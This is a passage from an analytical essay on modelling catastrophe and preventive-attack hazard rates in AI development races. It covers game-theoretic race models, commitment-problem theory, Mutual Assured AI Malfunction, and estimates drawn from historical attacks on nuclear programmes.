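The models differ most obviously in whether a firm or state can reverse its choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again. Tan's game ends with the first deployment, so there is no later behaviour to reward or punish.

The models also differ in who controls the risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the most capable firm's position affects the hazard, so a leader can lower it alone, though this shrinks its lead. In Tan's basic model, a firm that waits doesn't make its rival's deployment any safer. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if two firms are level and one is certain to keep racing, the other loses profits by slowing down without changing the frontier or the hazard.

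How the prize is divided also matters. In Tan's model the loser gets nothing, while in Fudenberg and Koh's the follower still earns profits. Splitting the prize equally in Tan's model raises the threshold for preemptive deployment to infinity, and a penalty that falls only on the deployer makes the danger count again in the decision to deploy.

A firm's restraint may influence its rivals even when firms are racing at an expected loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. According to the UChicago News summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too.

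Tan's assumptions seem a reasonable fit for the last days before a decisive deployment, if there is such a moment. Fudenberg and Koh's are a better fit for the years of gradual development that make up most of a takeoff model's timeline. The choice also determines how a survivable accident affects a simulation. If the accident leads firms to raise their estimate of the hazard, it favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Tan's the pace stays the same or increases.

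### Irreversible stopping, slow news and distrust

Tan's result requires more than an irreversible choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms, each of which advances at full speed until it stops for good. They justify the permanence by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. The hazard comes only from development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

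If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race's upper limit is the point where the hazard rate equals the proportional gain in profits from advancing further while an equally advanced rival stays put. Neither firm goes past this point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced at all.

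In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard rate is $0.2e^{0.4t}$ after $t$ units of development, and the limits are at about 1.9 and 3.5 units. The chance of a disaster is 44% by the time development reaches the lower limit and 78% by the upper. In the equilibrium they compute for this case, the firms continue to the upper limit.

Slow news makes stopping less attractive, because the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In a second example, with a hazard rate of 1 a year and a discount rate of 10% a year, this happens only if the average delay is more than 15 years, so slow news alone is a weak obstacle to stopping.

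Distrust is a bigger one. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. With an average delay of two years in the same example, the outcome depends on the chance that each firm gives its rival of being rational:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 17%, two rational firms may still race forever, but the maximum probability of this falls quickly as trust grows.

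These thresholds are so low because a hazard rate of 1 a year is extreme. If development were less dangerous, firms would have less reason to take a chance on their rival.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make a race harder to stop before it makes it easier. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, stopping together is an equilibrium when the news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. When the average delay is between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

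The result also changes if the danger persists after everyone has stopped. Firms then stop when the proportional gain in profits falls below

$$\frac{\lambda'(t)}{r + \lambda(t)}$$

where $\lambda'$ is how fast the hazard rate grows. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rate that grows by 0.05 a year, this threshold is 17% if the hazard rate is 0.2, but only 6% if it is 0.7. Firms that already live with severe danger have less future to protect, so they race for longer. A high but constant hazard doesn't stop them at all.

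### Adding responsive developers to a takeoff model

A modeller can't infer the hazard function from the capability path alone. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, two firms that start level at the safety threshold can follow the same pacing path whether the hazard slope is 3 or 300. No disaster happens on that path, so a naive fit would estimate a hazard of zero. If the firms later started to race with the original slope of 6.4, the fit would still give a zero chance of disaster within one unit of time, when the true chance is 80%. Fast progress is just as ambiguous, because racing is an equilibrium at any slope up to about 7.5. Developers may race because they think the technology is fairly safe, or because they fear it but don't expect their rivals to slow down.

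Each simulation run therefore needs both a hazard function and a rule for how developers respond. If the effective hazard lies between the cutoffs, the modeller also has to choose an equilibrium. The theory gives no probability for pacing or racing, so it is better to report results for each separately than to average them with invented weights. The modeller also needs a rule for how pacing can break down. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of racing forever after any departure can sustain pacing, so one detected departure could permanently switch a run from the slow path to the fast one.

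Survivable shocks restrain developers much less than the disasters in these models do. Suppose shocks arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ above the safety threshold, and each permanently cuts both firms' profits by a fraction $f$. Expected profits then fall as they would under a terminal disaster with hazard rate $f\lambda$. If each shock costs 10% of profits, firms in the example would have to expect five shocks per unit of time before pacing became possible. Market panics and temporary halts that hit everyone equally are therefore unlikely to slow a race much. Shocks that fall mainly on the leader give it a stronger reason to slow down, but if the shock is an attack, the hazard rate also depends on the rival's decisions.

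## Deriving the chance of attack from rivals' choices: race models with sabotage

An attack, unlike an accident, requires someone's decision, so a modeller can try to derive the hazard of attack from a government's reasons for attacking and what it could lose by doing so, instead of assuming a curve. The theory of war is a good place to start because it explains why a state that is falling behind a rival might begin a fight that leaves both worse off.

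### Why a declining state may strike first

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They can still fail to reach it if one side can't commit to honouring it later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes how this happens when power is shifting. To keep the peace, the rising side must promise the declining side at least as much as it could secure now by force. Once the rising side is strong, it may want to break the promise, and it will if the shift is large and fast enough. The declining side foresees this and fights before its power declines.

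Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, state the condition formally. Two states divide a benefit of 1 each period and discount the next period by a factor $\delta$. A war gives the winner everything from then on and costs the declining state $c$. Its chance of winning is $p_1$ now and only $p_2$ from the next period onward. The most that the rising state can offer today is the whole of today's benefit. From tomorrow, it will offer only enough to make fighting not worthwhile. The declining state therefore attacks if

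$$\frac{p_1}{1-\delta} - c \;>\; 1 + \delta\left(\frac{p_2}{1-\delta} - c\right)$$

For example, let $\delta = 0.9$, which makes the stream of benefits worth 10, and let $c = 1$. If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 60% to 40% in one period, war is worth 5 to it and peace at most 3.7, so it attacks. If the same drop takes four periods, at five points each, peace is worth slightly more than war in each period. The rising state can give up only one period's benefit at a time, which is enough to compensate for a slow decline but not for a sudden one. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) generalises this to a condition on how much power shifts per period.

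For AI, this is a reason to let the hazard depend on speed. It also suggests that history will be a poor guide, because *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large, rapid economic shifts in power as exceedingly rare. A fast takeoff could produce one within a few years.

The "war" in this condition can be economic. Liu and Wen apply the condition to embargoes and tariffs, and they interpret the American trade war that began in 2018 as an attempt to forestall China's rise. A modeller can therefore use the same condition for export cut-offs, with a lower cost. Liu and Wen also cite Schram (2021), in which a declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise and so avoids a full war. In the example above, sabotage that stretched the drop from one period to four would remove the motive for war, an effect that a model leaves out if sabotage can only trigger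 further attacks.

The problem would disappear if the rising state could bind itself not to use its AI against rivals. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the US could build its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and also to block attempts to create a model without that safeguard. He doubts the US would accept this limit.

Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power as much as the argument requires. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state with AGI still couldn't reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or block a nuclear attack. If that's right, even a huge lead in AI wouldn't let one nuclear power safely invade another. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a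 government could attack to prevent an advantage that its rival was never going to have.

### From a decision to a hazard rate

Suppose that a trailing state considers an attack from time to time. Let $s$ be the chance that the attack works, $q$ the chance that the leader's advantage will otherwise become decisive, and $D$ the loss to the trailing state if it does. The state attacks when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

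$$s\,q\,D > c$$

This gives a yes or no, while a hazard model needs a rate. The missing ingredient is variation in the cost, which changes with domestic politics, other crises and the quality of the opportunity. Outsiders can't see most of this. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on Fearon's theory, concludes that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If the state decides $\nu$ times a year and faces a new cost each time, the hazard rate is $\nu$ times the chance that the cost is below the benefit. For a lognormal cost with median $m$ and log-spread $\sigma$, that is

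$$\lambda = \nu\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(s\,q\,D/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The following figures are illustrative: a 50% chance of success, a loss of 100, a median cost of 20, a log-spread of 1 and one decision a year.

| Chance that the lead becomes decisive | Expected benefit of attacking | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.08 |
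| 20% | 10 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 20 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.76 |

The first doubling of $q$ more than quadruples the rate, and the last raises it by only half. If $q$ doubles with every half OOM of perceived lead, the rate rises more steeply at first than the exponential hazard functions used earlier, and more slowly later. It can never exceed the decision rate, which is a sensible limit for an attack that leaders must order.

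The chance of attack depends heavily on whether the cost changes between decisions. With a new cost each time and $q$ constant at 10%, the chance of at least one attack in ten yearly decisions is 58%. If the cost is instead a fixed trait of the government, such as its general attitude to war, the chance is 8%, because a government that doesn't attack in the first year won't attack in the next nine. It might attack later only if $q$ rises. If $q$ goes from 10% to 20%, a government that has held back so far has an 18% chance of attacking at its next decision, and no chance after that while $q$ stays at 20%. In the terms used earlier, changing costs create state risk and fixed costs create transition risk. Real costs are probably a mixture, so a simulation should draw one part of the cost once per run and the other part at each decision.

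The condition also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the state can reconsider once, a year later, and the lead can't become decisive before then. With a benefit of 10, that second chance is worth about 1, so the state attacks now only if the cost is below about 9, and its chance of attacking this year falls from 24% to 21%. But if the leader's data centres will be well protected by next year, the second chance is worth almost nothing and the chance of an attack this year returns to 24%. Defences that take a year to build can thus bring an attack forward, although in this example the much lower risk in later years more than offsets this.

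### What the leader can do about it

Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance, which change different terms of the formula. Denial, such as hardening or hiding facilities, lowers $s$. The threat of punishment raises $m$. Reassurance, such as transparency or shared technology, lowers $q$ or $D$. The rate depends on these terms only through the ratio $sqD/m$, so with $q$ starting at 20%, halving the chance of success, doubling the median cost or halving the chance of a decisive lead would each cut the rate from 0.24 to 0.08.

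In practice, punishment is less reliable than hardening because the victim must know who attacked, and Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may remain covert. Hardening works even when the attacker is unknown. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience as a strategy in itself, one that would help the US avoid disaster however fast AI progresses.

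Slowing down lowers $q$, as long as the rival notices. Hurrying raises $q$ but shortens the time in which the rival can act. Suppose a leader needs two years to get beyond the reach of an attack, and hurrying halves this time but doubles $q$.

| Chance of a decisive lead if the leader doesn't hurry | Chance of attack without hurrying | Chance of attack with hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 8% |
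| 20% | 39% | 39% |
| 40% | 63% | 53% |

Hurrying is therefore a bad idea while the rival is fairly relaxed, but may be worthwhile once the rival is very alarmed. Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues instead that speed is destabilising in itself, because racing makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. The table leaves out the accidents that worry Brundage, so it probably makes hurrying look better than it is.

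### What one attack does to the next

A successful attack shrinks the lead and with it the motive for another attack, but the victim may retaliate, which makes sabotage self-exciting.

Suppose that a successful attack lowers $q$ from 20% to 5% for two years. The attack rate falls from 0.24 to 0.02 per year, which prevents about 0.45 attacks. Half of all attacks fail, so the average attack prevents about 0.23 later ones. If the average attack also provokes more than 0.23 acts of retaliation, it increases the total number of attacks. Failed attacks increase the total most, because they provoke the victim without reducing the lead.

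Retaliation can also undo the calming effect. If the trailing state sets the leader back by half an order of magnitude and the leader then does the same to the trailing state, the lead, measured in orders of magnitude, returns to its original size, and so does the motive for the next attack. The modeller therefore has to record who attacked whom, because the total number of attacks doesn't show how the lead changed.

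### Who attacks whom

With three or more competitors, the model must also specify which rival each attacker targets. Economists study this with contest models, in which each competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) reviews this literature, including Konrad (2000), which lets contestants spend effort on sabotage as well as on their own chances, and Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), which surveys the work that followed.

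In another example with illustrative numbers, three states have AI efforts of 5, 3 and 2, and a successful attack halves the target's effort.

| Attacker | Target | Attacker's chance of winning before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Leader | 30% | 40% |
| Leader | Second | 50% | 59% |
| Third | Leader | 20% | 27% |
| Leader | Third | 50% | 56% |
| Third | Second | 20% | 24% |
| Second | Third | 30% | 33% |

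Every state does best by attacking its strongest opponent, and the second state has the most to gain. But if the second attacks the leader, the third also gets its 27%, without using its own resources or risking retaliation, so it has good reason to wait. This incentive grows with the number of competitors, so sabotage is mostly a danger in races between a few states. Halving a rival's effort raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 67% in a race between two equals, but only from 10% to 10.5% among ten.

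Contest models assume that the attacker wants to win, whereas under the commitment problem it only wants to avoid being dominated, so its own chance of winning hardly matters. The two views have different implications for Russia, which has little chance of winning an AI race. In a contest model, Russia would gain the least from an attack, but Delaney suggests that it may have more reason to attack than China because it can't compete in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, go further and suggest that states with weak AI programmes might prefer outright preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting or stealing the best models.

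In Baik and Lee's model, regions bid for a prize that harms some of the players, as an airport harms the people who live beside it. These players can sabotage their own region's bid. In the equilibria with sabotage, only the player with the most to lose in each region commits it, and the others free-ride. If states behave similarly, the hazard depends mainly on the state that fears the leader most, and adding more worried states barely raises it.

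### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. They think MAIM already describes the situation between the major powers, and they recommend making it more stable.

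According to MAIM, the hazard of serious attacks is low while the major powers advance together. It rises steeply when one of them tries to break away, above all by starting what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. If the rise is steep enough, the leader avoids triggering it and serious attacks are rare. As with firms that pace themselves, an absence of attacks would then be very weak evidence about the hazard of racing.

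Attacks also differ in severity. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine an escalation ladder that begins with cyberattacks and ends with strikes on data centres. A modeller can give each rung its own success rate and cost. If a cyberattack has a 20% chance of success but a median cost of 4, then with $q$ at 10% its rate is 0.24 a year, compared with 0.08 for the more forceful attack in the main example. Such a model therefore predicts frequent minor sabotage well before missile strikes.

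Critics doubt that the attacks would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of several RAND critics of MAIM, argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer such doubts by pointing to huge data centres that are hard to put underground, lax security at most labs and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. These positions are compatible if an attack only has to cause delay, because a state that needs six months to catch up can benefit from sabotage that could not stop a programme altogether.

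Jason Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough. They can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. If a rival stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing project, a state could also mistake this for a dash to superintelligence. Better spying might help, but the same spies could steal the technology, so spying could also raise tensions.

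The formula shows how much damage such errors do. Suppose that the trailing state's estimate of $q$ has a random error with a log-spread of 1, which means that about a third of its estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.7 or more. The error adds to the variation in cost, so $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}$ replaces $\sigma$. The rate rises from 0.02 to 0.07 for a restrained leader, whose true $q$ is 5%, and from 0.24 to 0.31 for a racing leader, whose true $q$ is 20%. The racing leader therefore suffers only about four times as many attacks as the restrained one, compared with 13 times as many without errors. Deterrence depends on this ratio, because it is the leader's reward for restraint. Arnold's objection is therefore serious even if errors barely change the rate for a leader that is already racing.

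Errors can also reinforce each other. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other is about to attack and decides to attack first. Each side's $\lambda$ would then depend on the other's, which the simple formula leaves out.

A fast takeoff might also be over before anyone decides what to do. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If a government under pressure considers an attack once a month on average, the chance that it makes no decision during the recursion is 63% if the recursion takes two weeks, but close to zero if it takes six months.

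Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different problem, which is that the threat may not deter. A leader that stops gives up its programme, and a leader that suffers an attack also loses its programme, so it might as well continue and hope. If the programme is worth $V$, an attack costs an additional $K$ and the chance of an attack is $a$, continuing is better whenever

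$$(1-a)V > aK$$

If $K = 0$, the leader continues unless an attack is certain, but if $K = V$, it stops once the chance of an attack exceeds 50%. Deterrence therefore requires attacks that do more than cancel the leader's gains, and such attacks are also more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a state that is determined to race, because they can steer it away from the riskiest methods, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. They propose inspections and other forms of verification to reduce the problems of bad intelligence and escalation, which they say come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair point for a modeller, since the hazard belongs in the model whether or not any government adopts MAIM as a policy. But the policy has to improve on what would happen without it,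 and the calculation above suggests that the improvement will be small unless verification works.

Delaney is one of the few people to put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

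The first two figures imply a 42% chance of attacks with that much effect. Assuming the dangerous period lasts three years, a constant rate of 0.18 a year would match this. Using a rate of 0.31 a year in 70% of runs and zero in the rest follows Delaney's reasoning more closely. Another such attack is then more likely in a run that has already had one.

### RAND's framework for preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), gives the most systematic list of what the hazard should depend on. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes the framework's four key variables in *Import AI 430*. The framework does not map these variables to parameters.

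| Variable | Parameter | What raises the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of the expected shift in power | $q$, and how fast it rises | Leaders expect a large, sudden and lasting advantage |
| Effectiveness of preventive strategies | $s$ | AI development depends on a few exposed sites |
| Costs of preventive strategies | $m$ | The attacker expects weak retaliation |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | $D$, and also $m$ | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger |

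The last variable affects a state's decision to attack in two ways. A state that expects its rival to abuse a decisive lead has more to lose if the rival gains one. And if the state thinks war is coming anyway, its net loss from fighting now is smaller than it seems, because it avoids the losses of a later war.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Delaney's 42% can be consistent with this because he also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage that cause enough delay, and most of those would not be wars. A model with an escalation ladder can represent both judgements, unlike one with a single "attack" event.

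Their other main finding is harder to reconcile with the models so far. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which would make the leader the attacker. The commitment problem still applies, because a leader whose monopoly is about to end is a declining state. The leader may also be better placed to attack, since it has seen what AGI can do and can perhaps use it in the attack, whereas a trailing state has to risk war on the basis of a forecast.

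A model therefore needs a second hazard rate that starts once the leader has AGI and rises as the follower catches up. The sum of this rate and the trailing state's hazard can be U-shaped in the lead, highest when the lead is very large or about to vanish. A hazard function that only rises with the lead would instead give the lowest risk when the leader's monopoly is about to end.

In this framework, if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states have time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark points out that convincing political leaders of AI's enormous power could make an attack more likely, because it would raise the perceived $q$ without any change in the technology.

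RAND recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. But MAIM's supporters advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might even want to leave AI projects open to cyberattack so that rivals don't need missiles. The disagreement is about how the leader would respond to being safer. Halving $s$ lowers the rate from 0.24 to 0.08 if nothing else changes, but if the leader uses its new safety to race until $q$ has doubled, the rate returns to 0.24 and the race is more dangerous in other ways.

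### What published models leave out

The formal models closest to this problem each contain some of the necessary parts. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which neither country can attack the other and both have the same information, so neither can misjudge who is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a capability gap and lets each state race or pause. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses for fear of losing control of AI, while the laggard races to take the lead. The laggard can catch up only by cutting corners on safety.

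*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage. In its simplest version, the US and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes all make the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both sides, such as misuse or misaligned AI. This matches the shared-disaster models, where greater danger could also lead to more restraint. However, Root treats the race as a series of games, so the result is a set of strategies rather than a rate of attacks along a capability path.

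The forum post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* estimates how much physical infrastructure a state would have to destroy and how far this would slow AI development. A modeller could use these estimates for $s$ and for the size of the setback.

None of these works combines a continuous capability path with a decision to attack that depends on an uncertain estimate of the lead, and then feeds the damage and retaliation back into the path. A modeller could build this, since each part exists separately. It would be harder to estimate two numbers in the formula that equilibrium analysis can't supply: how often a government seriously considers an attack, and how much the cost varies from one occasion to the next. Doubling the decision rate doubles the hazard at every level of AI progress, and at a $q$ of 5%, raising the log-spread of the cost from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the hazard by more than four.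 These numbers have to come from evidence about how governments have behaved, such as the record of attacks on nuclear programmes.

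## Finding data on rare disruptions

No state is known to have attacked another's AI programme to slow it down, so modellers have to estimate the hazard rate from a similar case. Nuclear programmes are the obvious choice because a bomb, like very capable AI, could give its owner a lasting advantage and takes years to build, which leaves rivals time to consider stopping it. There is less evidence for most other parameters, and almost none for a few.

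### Attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. The number of attacks depends on what counts as one. Their 2012 article, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, finds only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) analyses 16 attacks because it includes wartime raids. *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Horschig, 2024) identifies 70, most of them covert, by adding assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks.

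| What counts | Period | Attacks | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime strikes | 1941–2011 | 2 | 0.03 |
| All strikes on facilities | 1942–2007 | 16 | 0.24 |
| All attacks, including covert ones | 1942–2023 | 70 | 0.85 |

The highest rate is about 30 times the lowest. For AI, the first row best matches open preventive attack and the last best matches covert sabotage. The middle row is the least useful, because many wartime raids had little to do with nuclear progress. Iraq, for example, repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets.

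These rates cover the whole world and pool years with many nuclear programmes and years with few. A model of two AI rivals needs a rate per pair of countries, which is lower for most pairs and much higher for a few.

The attack formula in the previous section also requires an estimate of how often a government seriously considers attacking. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes at least seven pairs of countries in which one considered striking the other's programme before 2000 and held back. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked the US for help with a strike on South Africa in the 1970s. India considered attacking a Pakistani enrichment plant in 1982, in 1984 and again in 1986–87, and it once called off an approved raid at the last minute. India therefore seriously considered an attack about once every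 two years, half the rate in the earlier example. India was unusually worried, so most governments probably consider attacking less often, but some deliberations must still be secret.

### What made attacks more likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies diverged. Their coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of this size multiplies the odds by 17, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 124. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be zero, but its size is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures, which makes a calculation error unlikely but adds no new cases.

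More surprisingly, they found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to make states less willing to strike. If that held for AI, threats of punishment would barely raise the attacker's cost in the formula. But Fuhrmann's own case histories suggest that deterrence sometimes works. The US refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the military consequences, and an Indian official said India spared the Pakistani plant because "the international community would condemn us". With so few attacks, a statistical test could easily miss a real deterrent effect, so the case histories deserve at least as much weight as the statistical result.

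In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps used their results to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage often implied. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, and Iran had spread its facilities over many sites. On the night of 12–13 June 2025, Israel launched airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, military leaders and nuclear scientists (The Loop, *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*). A 2025 paper from the Italian institute IAI also mentions American operations against Iranian nuclear sites. At the end of February 2026, the US and Israel went to war with Iran.

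This doesn't refute the forecast, which never ruled out an attack. But a variable for past wars misses hostility like Israel's campaign of assassinations and sabotage, which began in about 2007. If the June 2025 attack counts as a third peacetime strike, the world rate is 0.035 strikes a year, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.10. That interval is too wide to justify a model that depends on the rate's second significant digit.

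### Did progress itself raise the risk?

A model in which the hazard depends on AI capability most needs evidence on whether states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme as it got closer to a bomb. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear programmes with the onset of militarised conflicts of all kinds, not just strikes on nuclear sites. They found that a state's risk of being attacked, especially over territory, rose as it came closer to acquiring nuclear weapons. The risk dropped sharply after it acquired them, though not below the level for states that had never tried.

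In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) tested the effect of progress more directly. They recoded the Fuhrmann and Kreps data into 22 episodes and classed a programme as close to success if US intelligence's lowest estimate of the time remaining was four years or less. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of peacetime cases when the bomb seemed close and in 1.9% when it didn't. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely when the bomb seemed close. If each case is one year of one programme, the chance of an attack over four years is 22% for a programme that seems close to success and 7% for one that doesn't.

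These percentages could be based on very few attacks. One attack in 17 years near success and two in 105 years further away would produce them, and so would three in 50 and three in 158. In the first case, moving the one attack near success to the other group would reverse the result. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Bas and Coe had intelligence estimates only from the US, so they used those for other potential attackers, and they "tentatively imputed" serious consideration of attacks on Libya in 2003 and on Iran in 2003 and 2005. They report that leaving out their changes to the attack data doesn't alter their results qualitatively.

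Israel's peacetime raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 count against the idea that getting close to a bomb triggers an attack. Bas and Coe assume that nobody thought either country was close before the raids, since neither had finished building a suitable reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that states have attacked enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option rather than those on the threshold of a weapon.

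Progress seems to make governments much more likely to consider an attack seriously, but only somewhat more likely to carry one out. Attacks increase 3-fold and serious consideration 14-fold, which suggests that a scare is less than a quarter as likely to end in a strike when the bomb is near. Part of this difference may come from missing records, because a government that briefly thought about bombing an early programme and dropped the idea probably left few documents. But there is also good reason to expect a real difference, because advanced programmes can be harder to destroy. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, whereas Iran had at least six that mattered. In the attack formula, progress raises $q$, the chance of a decisive advantage, and lowers $s$, the chance that an attack works, so the attack rate stays the same if $q$ doubles while $s$ halves.

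These ratios give a rough range for $b$, the slope of the exponential hazard function. The slope depends on how many OOM the modeller decides separate "far from success" from "close". If it is 2 OOM, the rise in attacks implies a slope of $\ln(6/1.9)/2 \approx 0.6$, and if it is 4 OOM, the slope is 0.3. Using serious consideration instead of attacks gives 1.3 and 0.7. The value of 0.8 in the earlier examples is therefore defensible for crises but probably too steep for attacks. This range assumes that the effect is real and carries over from bombs to AI.

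### How far the comparison goes

In past attacks on nuclear programs, the attacker was usually ahead. Israel had its own arsenal when it bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the US had one when it bombed Iraq. The usual worry about AI is instead that a trailing state will attack the leader. The nuclear cases fit Burdette and Demelash's suggestion that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* also supports this, since in the study it accompanies, a larger initial power gap makes preventive conflict more likely, while rivals approaching parity are not especially dangerous. A hazard rate based on nuclear strikes should therefore be used mainly to model the leader's decision to attack a follower. For the trailing state's decision, the best cases are probably Egypt's plans in 1967 and Libya's wish to strike the same Israeli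 site in 1981, neither of which led to an attack.

The other big difference is who the rivals are. The successful raids all hit much weaker countries, which had little ability to hit back. Fuhrmann's survey contains three peacetime cases in which people in one major power considered striking another's nuclear programme: the US against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the US against China in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union against China in 1969. The second is the nearest to an AI race. President Kennedy's options ranged from infiltrating Taiwanese saboteurs to using tactical nuclear weapons, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without being attacked. None of the three cases led to an attack, but with so few cases, the chance of attack could still be as high as 63% per case at the usual 5% level.

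A nuclear programme also has a recognisable end. A test explosion shows everyone that it is too late for an easy attack, which would explain the drop in risk that Sobek and colleagues found. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a rival might not know when to stop considering an attack, and a leader might not be able to prove that it is too late. Anyone who includes the same drop in a hazard model for AI has to specify what event would cause it.

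### Contagion between shocks

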